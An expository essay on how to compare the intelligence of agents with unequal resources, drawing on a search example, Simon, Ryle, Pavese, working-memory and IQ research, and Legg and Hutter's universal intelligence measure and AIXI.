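# Skill, Resources and Intelligence: How to Compare Agents with Different Endowments

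## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People usually judge which of two agents is more intelligent by what each achieves. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts towards goals, so a person, a crow, a chess program and a firm all count. What an agent achieves depends on how well it thinks and on the resources it has to think with, such as time, memory, speed, data, knowledge and tools. When two agents have different resources, the better result may come from better thinking or only from greater resources. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about which of the two should count as intelligence.

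For example, two agents might have to find one surname in a sorted directory of 1,000,000 entries. Agent A opens the directory at the middle, checks whether the name comes earlier or later, discards the wrong half and repeats. Each look halves what remains, and 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576, so A never needs more than 20 looks. Agent B reads from the first entry until it finds the name, which may take 1,000,000 looks, but it works 100,000 times faster. If one of A's looks takes one unit of time, A needs at most 20 units and B at most 10. The gap is wider on average, with A needing about 19 units and B about 5.

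Whether A or B counts as more intelligent depends on how we compare them. An outcome-based comparison ranks agents by what they achieve, regardless of what goes on inside them. Someone who sees only the answers arriving will judge this way and say B. A process-based comparison ranks agents by how they reach their results. Someone who watches the two at work will say A, because B's only method is to read everything, which works because B is fast.

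The distinction has a precedent in theories of rationality. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), observed that his two disciplines meant different things by "rational". Economists meant behaviour that suits the agent's goals in its circumstances, which is substantive rationality, while psychologists meant behaviour that results from appropriate deliberation, which is procedural rationality. Simon's example was the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. The problem has one right answer, but a person may reach it by a good method or a poor one, and one cannot tell which from the diet alone. Simon added that questions of method arise only for limited thinkers, because an omniscient being would see every consequence at once and would not need an efficient procedure.

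A's advantage also depends on the list being in order. If the directory were shuffled, halving would be useless, and A would have to read entry by entry as B does, at a hundred-thousandth of B's speed. A better method can help only where the task has some pattern to exploit. Newell and Simon (1976) pointed out in *Computer Science as Empirical Enquiry* that when solutions are placed entirely at random, no searcher can show more intelligence than another, though one may have better luck.

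Skill is how well an agent's methods turn given resources into success at a kind of task. A cognitive resource is anything an agent uses in thinking that could be larger or smaller without changing the agent's methods. Speed is a resource because B would still read the list from the top at half its speed, whereas starting in the middle would be a different method. This definition of a resource is close to one that the psychologist Donald Norman and the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow gave in 1975. A course handout, *Resource Allocation Theory*, quotes them listing processing effort and the various forms of memory capacity as resources.

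Human short-term memory shows how skill and resources work together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports estimates of short-term memory's capacity from about seven items down to four. Eight unrelated words will strain it, but someone who groups the same eight into "yellow dog", "red apples", "catching frisbees" and "city park" has only four things to hold. This better method lets the person remember more words with the same capacity.

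An agent's endowment is all the resources available to it, whether or not it uses them. A budget is the amount of a resource that the agent may use on a given task. For example, a chess player's endowment may include decades of life, while the time budget for a game is two hours.

### Sorting the resources

An agent uses up some resources as it thinks, such as time, energy and samples. Samples belong in this group because each new observation adds to the number used. Memory size, speed and stored knowledge remain when the task is over, so they need to be measured differently. For example, we measure time by the total used, but memory by the most in use at any one moment, because the same memory cell can be reused during the task.

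*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that any computation taking t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can run in memory that grows only as the square root of t log t. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 4,500 cells for 1,000,000 steps. The previous bound, t divided by log t, had stood for 50 years and gives about 50,000. The method saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which takes more time. An agent short of memory may therefore match one that has plenty, provided it can wait, so the task has no single memory requirement.

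A list of an agent's resources that includes speed, time and steps counts one thing twice, because speed multiplied by time gives the number of steps the agent can take. When an agent uses its resources also matters. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper on how to define and test intelligence in machines, distinguishes the computation used to produce a skill from the computation used to exercise it. It also counts time, energy and exposure to risk against an agent.

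Resources also differ in where they are. Internal resources, such as memory and native speed, go with the agent from task to task. External resources are ones it finds or borrows, such as a notebook, a calculator or a colleague. In a comment on *Optimization*, a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a reader said he might put together a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but would probably manage only a litter on a desert island. Only his external resources would differ between the two places. In the search example, the order of the list is an external resource. Somebody sorted those 1,000,000 entries, which takes about 20 million comparisons by a standard method, and only A benefits from that work.

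Knowledge is hard to place in this scheme because it can be both a resource and a product of skill. It looks like a lasting internal resource, since an agent can know more or fewer facts and still reason in the same way. But an agent acquires much of its knowledge by thinking, so what it knows today may be the result of skill it used earlier. Suppose a newcomer read the whole directory last week and remembers where every name is. It finds the entry in one look and beats both A and B, but the comparison leaves out the 1,000,000 looks it made last week. If someone had given it an index instead, it would do just as well today without having used any skill.

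Knowledge can also affect which method an agent uses. A could not halve the list without knowing that halving works. Simon described studies which found that chess experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move, because they have stored many familiar patterns and ways of exploiting them. Without those patterns, an expert would have to choose moves in some other way.

The problem is practical as well as conceptual. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) describes two AI systems that take an IQ test, one of them trained on material related to the test. That system may score higher even if the other is superior in its other abilities, and modern training sets are so large that nobody can easily check for the overlap. One old answer is to count both what an agent knows and its capacity to learn. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter,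 2007) gathers 70-odd definitions, including one by the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon: "The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed." This adds together two quantities even though an agent can have much of one and little of the other, as the newcomer with the index shows. A cleaner convention treats whatever an agent knows at the start of a task as part of its endowment, and what it works out from there as evidence of its skill. This is only a convention, though, and the verdict can change depending on when the task is taken to start.

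### Three meanings of "more intelligent"

Even with the resources sorted, "more intelligent" remains ambiguous. It can mean achieving more, as in Ben Goertzel's definition in the same collection, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", which doesn't mention cost. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) similarly treats efficiency and cost as having instrumental value, through what they contribute to the range of things an agent can do now and to its capacity to adapt later.

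It can also mean achieving more with the same resources, or as much with fewer. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, proposes that if two agents have the same goal and information, the one that reaches the goal using fewer resources, such as energy, could count as more intelligent. If a ball has gone over a fence, the direct route to it is the intelligent one. But Lawrence adds that if the garden belongs to an angry neighbour, a roundabout route with some cover may be better overall, so one has to count the bad consequences of an action as well as the resources needed to perform it.

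It can also mean making the best use of whatever resources one has. Ray Kurzweil's entry in the collection, which defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally, suggests this reading. We then compare each agent with the best that its own equipment would allow, so a poorly equipped agent can do as well as a well-equipped one.

A third searcher shows how the meanings differ. Agent C reads the directory from a tape that moves only forwards, past 10,000 entries in each unit of time. It cannot jump to the middle, so it may need 100 units, and no search method would improve on that worst case. A cannot improve on its worst case either, since 19 looks are enough for at most 524,287 entries, fewer than the directory holds. B takes up to 10 units, but if its equipment lets it jump about in the list, it could finish in 0.0002 units by halving.

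| Agent | Longest search, in units of time | Most looks, with equal speed and access to the list | Longest search compared with the best its own equipment allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (halves the list) | 20 | 20 | equal |
| B (reads everything, fast) | 10 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 times as long |
| C (reads a tape) | 100 | 1,000,000 | equal |

B achieves the most, followed by A and then C. Given the same means, A would achieve the most, and B and C would tie. A and C tie for making the best use of their own means, and B comes last. Few people would call C as intelligent as A, even though C wastes nothing.

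There may be no single concept behind all three. Chen recalls that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap examined the quarrels over "probability" and found that some writers meant the degree to which evidence confirms a statement, others meant long-run frequency, and no broader concept covered both. Chen hopes to avoid that outcome for intelligence, and reasonably wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether one compares two people or a person and a machine. But the three meanings already give different answers in the table, which compares three simple searchers on one task, so the ambiguity cannot come only from the difference between people and machines.

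### An exchange in 2006

An exchange at an early workshop on general AI shows how easily people slide from one meaning to another. The workshop took place in Washington, DC, on 20 and 21 May 2006, according to dblp's bibliographic record, *AGI 2006*. KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006) reported that the organisers wanted the field to move from specialised programs towards "artificial general intelligence". Yudkowsky describes the exchange in a blog post, *Effortless Technique*. During a discussion of how to define intelligence, a researcher he does not name suggested measuring it by an agent's processing cycles per second, bits of memory and bits of sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky replied with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that one should regard lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced. He argued that an agent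 that uses more memory, processing power and bandwidth for the same task is less intelligent. In *Optimization* he turned this idea into a proposal to divide what an agent achieves by the resources it uses.

One reader of *Effortless Technique* objected that two agents that accomplish the same task are equally intelligent, whatever resources each consumes. This is the plainest form of the outcome-based view. A much later commenter argued that the researcher was describing power, in line with the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems grow more capable with more computation and data. The commenter said that Yudkowsky had changed the subject from power to efficiency by adding "to accomplish the same task" in his reply.

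The rejoinder is right about that phrase. When both agents do the same task, we can't see whether larger equipment lets one do more, so we can compare only the time and other resources each one uses to complete it. But the original proposal still fails as a measure, because cycles, bits and bandwidth are an endowment, and an endowment reliably predicts achievement only while methods stay fixed. For example, B has 100,000 times A's speed but finishes in only half the time.

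The idea of counting resources has also persisted. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems against a well-educated adult on ten abilities worth 10% each, and four of the ten are general knowledge, working memory, long-term memory storage and speed. The tests measure what a system can do with its memory rather than how many bytes it has, so they only partly resemble the 2006 proposal. Still, a system could score higher just by becoming faster.

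Yudkowsky's reply also shifts from the resources an agent has, which the researcher was counting, to the resources it uses. The rejoinder does not address this shift. An agent that has an enormous memory but solves the problem using only a small part of it would rate highly on the researcher's measure, and the unused memory would not lower its rating on Yudkowsky's.

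## Skill and capacity in human intelligence

The three searchers were easy to compare because we could specify their methods and their equipment separately. With people, we see only the performance and have to infer how much of it comes from method and how much from equipment. Some philosophers hold that acting intelligently means acting with skill. Many psychologists hold that people differ in intelligence largely because they differ in capacity, meaning how much they have of some internal resource, such as memory or speed.

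### Intelligence as skill

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the "intellectualist legend", the view that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers some rule or truth about what to do and then applies it. On this view, a chef has to recite a recipe inwardly before cooking from it. Ryle replied that people can also consider rules well or badly. A man about to rescue a swimmer, for example, would be silly to call to mind a cooking recipe. If every intelligent act had to follow an intelligent act of considering, that earlier act would need another before it, and nobody could ever start. Ryle wrote that "What distinguishes sensible from silly operations is not their parentage but their procedure", meaning that some acts must be intelligent because of the way the agent performs them.

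Ryle's "procedure" is something an observer can judge from behaviour, not a hidden mental process. A clown and a clumsy man may trip in exactly the same way, but the clown does it on purpose, after much rehearsal, where the children can see him and without hurting himself. A single success is not enough to reveal the procedure. If a soldier hits the bull's-eye, we find out whether he was lucky by seeing whether his shots still land near the centre when the wind strengthens and the target moves. This test is process-based because it considers more than the result, but it doesn't require looking inside the agent. Many readers have taken that for behaviourism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* rejects that reading.

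Ryle also distinguished intelligence from knowledge. He pointed out that a well-informed person can be silly, and that someone who is good at judging arguments may be bad at remembering facts.

The philosopher Carlotta Pavese, in *Intelligence Socialism*, gives the skill view an explicit argument. Her target is "elitism", the view that only intellectual or theoretical skills, such as chess and mathematics, are intelligent, or that they are especially so. She calls her own view socialism because it puts embodied skills such as carpentry and gymnastics on the same footing. By a skill she means an ability that corresponds to an area of learned expertise. That is narrower than skill in the sense of how well an agent's methods work, since an agent need not have learned its methods. Her argument has four premises:

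1. Behaviour is intelligent if it is goal-directed, flexible and adaptive.
2. Skilled behaviour is goal-directed.
3. Skilled behaviour is flexible: it changes appropriately when circumstances change.
4. Skilled behaviour is adaptive: it changes appropriately in the light of experience.

It follows that all skilled behaviour is intelligent, simply because it is skilled.

Pavese takes the first premise from philosophers and cognitive scientists who wanted to explain what makes any behaviour intelligent. She argues that insisting intelligent behaviour must also be theoretical assumes the point in dispute. The example of the clown, who has a goal in falling over, is enough to support the second premise. For the third, she cites competition climbers, who face unfamiliar routes with little time to inspect them, and potters, who are more likely to succeed with new shapes if they are more skilled.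 A zebra finch's inborn song, by contrast, never changes. To show that the fourth premise applies even to experts, who may seem to have finished learning, she cites Crossman's 1959 study of cigar rollers, in which workers were still getting faster after seven years and more than ten million cigars.

Pavese borrows a comparison from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who observed that intelligence can be understood as being like money, which most people have some of, or like wealth, which only people with more than the average have. Her four premises show that skilled behaviour is intelligent in the money sense. They do not show which of two agents is more intelligent, and they give no reason to think that more skill always means more intelligence.

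The conditions also have an awkward result for agent A, which finds a surname by halving the directory. A searches more skilfully than B, but it fails the fourth condition because it halves the list in the same way every time and learns nothing from one search to the next. Ryle would probably have classed it with his well-drilled circus seal, whose trainer deserves the credit for its flawless tricks.

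To show that the two kinds of skill are equally intelligent, Pavese must also argue from effects to causes. Embodied and intellectual skills share the three features, and similar effects have similar causes, so similar cognitive processes probably produce both. She adds that the two kinds of skill share a structure. A carpenter makes indefinitely many objects from a limited set of tools and operations, much as a mathematician proves indefinitely many theorems from a few axioms. The inference from effects to causes is riskier than the first argument, since A and B both find every name in the directory by processes that have almost nothing in common. Pavese accepts that a giant look-up table might behave intelligently without being intelligent, but replies that the laws of nature rule out such a table.

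Pavese acknowledges that ordinary usage counts against her view. People readily infer that a maths genius is a genius, but hesitate to infer that a soccer genius is one. She replies that if the same cognitive structures underlie both, the wider use of the word picks out a more natural category, but this reply is only as strong as the inference from effects to causes.

Philosophers also disagree about what skill consists of. *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context* (Kremer, 2017) describes Jason Stanley's charge that the legend was a straw man, and his own view that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. *Intellectualisms* (Pavese, 2026) uses knowledge to explain the distinctive features of skill and intelligence, but does not identify either with knowledge. If that is right, some of what looks like skill belongs to the endowment, under the convention that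 whatever an agent knows at the start of a task counts as a resource.

### The practice objection

A skill may be mostly the result of long practice. If two people play chess equally well, but one has studied for 1,000 hours and the other for 10,000, many people would call the faster learner more intelligent. Performance reflects both how well a person thinks and how much exposure they have had, and we cannot separate the two by watching the performance.

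Pavese uses the cigar rollers to show that experts go on adapting, but they became faster by rolling more cigars, so a worker's speed depends partly on how many cigars that worker has rolled. She also cites an estimate that in many skills speed improves with the number of trials according to a power law, which means that improvement continues at a declining rate.

Ryle also answered the objection that skills are only habits. He argued that we acquire habits through drill and intelligent capacities through training. A recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the same motions until he can do them without thinking, but nobody learns to read a map that way. Training develops the judgment of the pupil, who then learns from each performance how to do the next one better.

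Pavese does not answer the practice objection directly, but some of her work bears on it. In *The Epistemology of Skills* she argues that people become experts only through deliberate practice, in which they try to find and correct their mistakes, and that rote repetition is not enough. Her best example is the high jumper Dick Fosbury. In 1963 he could not clear the minimum height for high school competitions using the straddle, then the usual technique, in which the jumper goes over the bar face down. He worked out that if he went over backwards, he could lift his legs clear while his centre of mass passed below the bar. He refined this technique for five years, while most other jumpers spent their years of practice on the straddle, and he won the Olympic title in 1968.

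These replies show that exposure is not enough for skill, because two people can spend the same number of hours on an activity and end up with different methods. They don't address the case of the two chess players, who may both have practised deliberately although one needed ten times as long. Pavese also concedes a point that helps the objector. She says that if athletes turned out to be less innovative than mathematicians, the likely reason would be that coaches rely on imitation, and that athletes taught differently could become more innovative and so more intelligent. On that account, the intelligence in a performance depends partly on how someone else trained the performer. One way to avoid this result is to identify intelligence with the ability to acquire skills, as Chollet does, instead of with the skills themselves.

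### Intelligence as capacity

Psychologists who study differences between people usually begin with test scores. The capacity that has interested them most is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* describes a task in which a person sees the letters H, N and C, followed by the instruction "Add 4", and has to answer L, R, G. Moving one letter four places along the alphabet is easy, but it is hard to remember the letters already moved while working on the next.

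In *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?*, Kyllonen and Christal (1990) gave tests of working memory and reasoning to four groups of 723, 412, 415 and 594 people. They used factor analysis to estimate what the tests of each ability had in common, and found correlations of .80 to .90 between the two abilities. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, which here is 64% to 81%. But the two abilities were not quite the same, since reasoning was more closely related to general knowledge and working memory to processing speed.

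Later estimates of the correlation between working memory and intelligence vary widely. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, pooled 86 samples and found an average correlation of .479 between working memory and general intelligence, which means the two share only 23% of their variance. They concluded that the two are distinct. Critics replied that averaging the correlations between individual tests had produced too low a figure. A chapter by Conway and colleagues cites two reanalyses that put the correlation with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, at .72 and .85. The .72 estimate is based on 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults.

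The higher figures are probably more accurate for reasoning, because any single test also measures things specific to that test. But even a correlation of .85 leaves 28% of the variation unexplained, so the critics also reject the idea that working memory and reasoning are the same ability.

The links with speed are weaker. Deary, Der and Ford (2001), in *Reaction Times and Intelligence Differences*, tested 900 Scots in their fifties. Scores on an intelligence test correlated at -.31 with the time people took to respond to a single signal and at -.49 with the time they took to choose among four responses. The correlations are negative because shorter times went with higher scores. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found an average correlation of about -.24 across many measures of speed.

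Brain volume predicts about as little. Pietschnig and colleagues (2022), in *Of Differing Methods, Disputed Estimates and Discordant Interpretations*, combined data on more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of .24 with IQ, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. They reran the analysis under many assumptions, and most reasonable versions gave values in the mid-.20s. They also found signs that selective reporting had somewhat inflated the published results. Someone who knew only two people's brain sizes would guess which of them had the higher IQ slightly more accurately than chance.

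### Why a correlation is not enough

A correlation between capacity and intelligence can't establish that being more intelligent consists in having more capacity. Tall people tend to do better at basketball, but height is not part of basketball skill. Intelligence may likewise lie in people's methods, and capacity may just help people use good ones. Or some third factor may raise scores for both capacity and intelligence.

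Which traits correlate with success also depends on how the agents in the sample differ. Imagine 100 copies of agent B, all reading the directory from the top but at different speeds. Speed would perfectly predict the order in which they finished, and a researcher who tested only these copies might conclude that being good at searching means being fast. Agent A would not fit this pattern, because a reader who starts at the top would have to read 50,000 times as fast as A to match A's longest search. People are a little like the copies of B, since they have the same kind of brain and, within one country, fairly similar schooling. Differences in capacity could therefore explain much of the variation among people without explaining what makes any of them intelligent.

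Memory scores, too, reflect skill as well as capacity. In *On the Division of Short-Term and Working Memory*, Unsworth and Engle compare simple span tasks, in which people repeat a list, with complex span tasks, in which they do other work between the items. They conclude that both largely measure the same basic processes, including rehearsal. A person who rehearses more effectively will score as if they had more capacity.

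Unsworth and Engle had reported a more direct test in 2005. If intelligent people reason well because they can hold more in mind, a large working memory should help most on the problems that require the most memory. They sorted the problems in a standard reasoning test by how much memory each required, and found that the correlation between working memory and performance was about the same at every level. They suggested that control of attention connects the two abilities. If so, the link between memory and reasoning may depend more on how people use their memory than on how much of it they have.

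### Experiments that separate skill from capacity

The most informative studies are those in which either skill or capacity changes while the other seems to stay the same. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) read out digits at one per second to a student known as SF, who had to repeat them in order. More than 230 hours of practice over about 20 months raised his span from 7 digits to 79. SF was a keen runner, and he began to code groups of three or four digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He coded other groups as ages or dates, and later arranged the groups into larger groups so that he could recall them in order. When the researchers switched from digits to letters, his span fell back to about 6.

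SF's score on a standard test of memory capacity had risen elevenfold, with no sign that the capacity itself had grown. Such a test therefore measures capacity only among people who use similar methods. This supports the skill view, but the case also supports the practice objection. Few people would say that SF had become much more intelligent, since his new ability took 230 hours to acquire and didn't extend even to letters. It also relied on his existing knowledge of running times. If anything in the experiment showed his intelligence, it was his invention of the code. The contrast between digits and letters was observed in only one person.

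In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct the board. When the positions came from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared. A larger memory would have helped with both kinds of board, so the master must have been drawing on familiar patterns.

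Gobet and Simon (1996) later corrected this result in *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill*. Across a number of experiments, they found that stronger players usually keep a small advantage even on random boards. They attributed this to the familiar patterns that occasionally appear on random boards, since stronger players know more patterns. The original conclusion still mostly holds, because the advantage is far greater with real positions. But capacity is somewhat related to chess skill. In *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) pooled the available studies and found that fluid reasoning, short-term memory and processing speed each correlated with chess skill at about .25.

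A person who has lost an important capacity can improve at a skill. Pavese discusses the patient H.M., who could not form new memories of facts or events after brain surgery for epilepsy. Over ten trials he still became better at tracing a star when he could see it, his hand and the pencil only in a mirror. Pavese warns against inferring that such a skill needs no factual knowledge, because H.M. needed reminding at each trial what a pen and a mirror were.

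Training studies try to change capacity itself. If intelligence consists in capacity, enlarging working memory should make people more intelligent. *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (Jaeggi et al., 2008) reported that it did. Volunteers watched a square move around a screen while listening to letters, and signalled whenever the position or the letter matched the one a set number of steps earlier. After 8 to 19 days of practice, they had improved more on reasoning tests than people who had not trained, and those who trained for longer gained more. But the comparison group was given no task, so the trained group may have done better because they expected to improve and tried harder.

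*No Evidence of Intelligence Improvement After Working Memory Training* (Redick and colleagues, 2013) dealt with this by giving one comparison group a different demanding task, and found no gain in intelligence after 20 sessions. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training improved people's scores on other working-memory tests, but there was no convincing evidence that it improved reasoning when the comparison group had also done some kind of training. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2023) reached a similar conclusion about cognitive training in general.

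These results are evidence against the claim that memory exercises make people more intelligent, but weaker evidence against the capacity view. That view predicts a rise in intelligence only if capacity rises, and the training may not have raised capacity. Like SF, the volunteers may have found better methods for a narrow range of tasks. A decisive trial would have to enlarge a person's working memory without changing their methods, and no known form of training does that.

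### What an intelligence test holds fixed

IQ tests deal with unequal resources by equalising the ones an examiner can control. Everyone gets the same instructions and materials, and many parts have a fixed time limit. The rules exclude most external resources, such as calculators, notes and help from other people. In the arithmetic part of the Wechsler scales, a widely used set of IQ tests, people work without pencil and paper. Examiners also compare each person with others of the same age, which makes some allowance for years of experience.

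People given equal time can still do different amounts of thinking. Someone who thinks twice as fast gets through twice as many steps in the same 20 minutes, so a time limit turns differences in speed into differences in score. Without a limit, slower people could catch up, but those willing to persist would spend more time than the rest. Examiners can't equalise working memory under either rule. The Wechsler scales count both working memory and processing speed towards the total score, so capacity is part of what they measure.

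The rules cannot remove the effects of earlier learning either. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, analysed data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by between 1 and 5 points. Familiarity with the test also raises scores. Hausknecht and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in Selection*, found that people who retake a cognitive ability test gain about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, or about 4 IQ points.

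The choice of tasks also determines whose practice counts. Pavese points out that the main intelligence tests concentrate on verbal, logical and mathematical skills and leave out manual dexterity and motor coordination. They therefore draw on a mathematician's years of practice but not on most of a carpenter's.

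## Intelligence as success across many environments

An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age, on tasks that the test's designers picked. Both features make it unsuitable for comparing a person, a rat and a computer program. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure meant to cover all three. They drew on definitions they had collected to describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned this description into a formula. Their measure is the purest outcome-based account, because the score depends only on what the agent achieves.

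### Building the formula

In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, so whoever designs the environment sets the task by deciding what earns reward, as an animal trainer does with food. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count could discover this and change its guess.

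The formula starts with the agent's expected total reward in a single environment, averaged over all possible chance outcomes. Totals are hard to compare when the rounds never end. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and earns 1.0 per round after that. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Which did better depends on how much early reward matters. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so each environment's rewards already determine how much early success counts relative to late success.

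They then include every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. Without this restriction, the set would contain environments that nobody could describe finitely or run as a test.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure an environment's complexity, K, as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it, whereas a long random string usually has no short program. Each environment gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus K, so every extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight.

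The justification for the weights is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated rule also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. K also does not measure difficulty. A very complicated environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does has a high K but is easy.

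Multiplying each expected reward by its weight and adding up the results gives the agent's universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and the sum runs over all the environments.

A toy case with three environments and two agents shows how the weights work. In the first environment, pulling one of two levers gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The third is chess. The programs here are far shorter than real ones would be, to keep the arithmetic simple.

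| Environment | K, in bits | Weight | Generalist's expected reward | Chess specialist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levers | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Alternation | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.277 | 0.116 |

Both agents would total 1.5 without the weights. The weights give the generalist more than twice the specialist's score, because perfect chess adds only 1/64 to the specialist's total. Legg and Hutter similarly expect Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to score below a very basic learning program because it can only play chess.

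### The player in the thirteenth round

Legg and Hutter wanted the score to reward good judgement, not luck. They imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" for each one. The player gets the note only by answering yes, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes. A dim player who has missed the pattern may happen to say no in that round and live. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

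The formula leads to the same verdict without anyone having to inspect the players' reasoning. In the game with the gun, the player who says no in round 13 earns more. But the sum also includes the ordinary game, which gets more weight because its program lacks the extra rule and is therefore shorter. Suppose each note is worth 0.05 and the extra rule takes 10 bits to describe. In the ordinary game, always saying yes earns 0.05 more than saying no once. In the game with the gun, it earns 0.35 less, since the player collects 12 notes instead of 19, but that game has only 1/1,024 of the ordinary game's weight, which reduces the loss to about 0.0003. The formula reveals luck by varying the conditions, as Ryle's test of the soldier's shot does.

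### From random choice to AIXI

To check that the measure puts agents in a sensible order, Legg and Hutter describe a series of increasingly capable simple agents. The first acts at random. The next keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations, and takes the most promising action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It cannot master the alternation game because its table does not connect an action with the previous one, but an agent whose table covers the last two rounds can.

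The highest of the four agents tries to maximise the sum of its next two rewards. This helps in a game on a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for none and then slide down for a larger one. All rewards halve with each round. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, while one that always climbs collects 1/3. Yet an agent that considers only its next reward will rest, except when it makes an occasional random move.

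Lengthening the table mostly adds memory. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, a table for one round has 40 entries and a table for two rounds has 1,600, even leaving out the rewards. A single program that kept statistics on as many past rounds as its memory could hold would move up this part of the ranking whenever it was given more memory. Looking ahead improves the method, because the agent uses the same table better with a little extra calculation. Both changes raise the score, so we can't tell from the size of a gain whether it came from memory or method.

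The formula treats an agent as a function that turns the history so far into a next action. It places no limit on the agent's inner workings, and Legg and Hutter allow even functions that no computer could calculate. The highest score therefore goes to AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computation that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted as in the formula. As observations arrive, it drops the hypotheses they contradict and updates the weights of the others. It then considers every possible future under the remaining hypotheses and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

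No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in every case. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as a formal definition more than an algorithm. AIXI ranks first by construction because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, the score uses the same weighted sum that AIXI maximises.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still places AIXI at the top of the scale. It argues that the score should improve with more computation and data, given the right algorithms, though brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains. It also warns against comparing AIXI, which starts without experience, with an AI model that has already been trained. A fair comparison would first give AIXI the same training data. The two agents would still have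 different amounts of computation.

### Why Legg and Hutter ignore computing resources

Several of the definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected, including Kurzweil's, mention limited resources. They call this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, every real agent already works under them and a definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, someone might invent a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

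They still regard efficiency as a key goal of AI research, but they describe it as getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation, which treats intelligence as separate from efficiency. One kind of efficiency does affect their score, because an agent that needs fewer rounds to learn a task starts earning reward sooner.

The claim that resource limits are superfluous overlooks that agents' limits differ. Everyone has a finite brain, but that does not settle how to compare a large one with a small one. The rat is a better argument, and it is compatible with the case of the two equally good chess players who had studied for different lengths of time. People who would ignore the size of the rat's brain may still call the faster learner more intelligent, and Legg and Hutter's measure can be consistent with both judgements, provided the chess players start from scratch. Experience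 affects the score because learning takes up rounds, whereas brain size is not in the formula.

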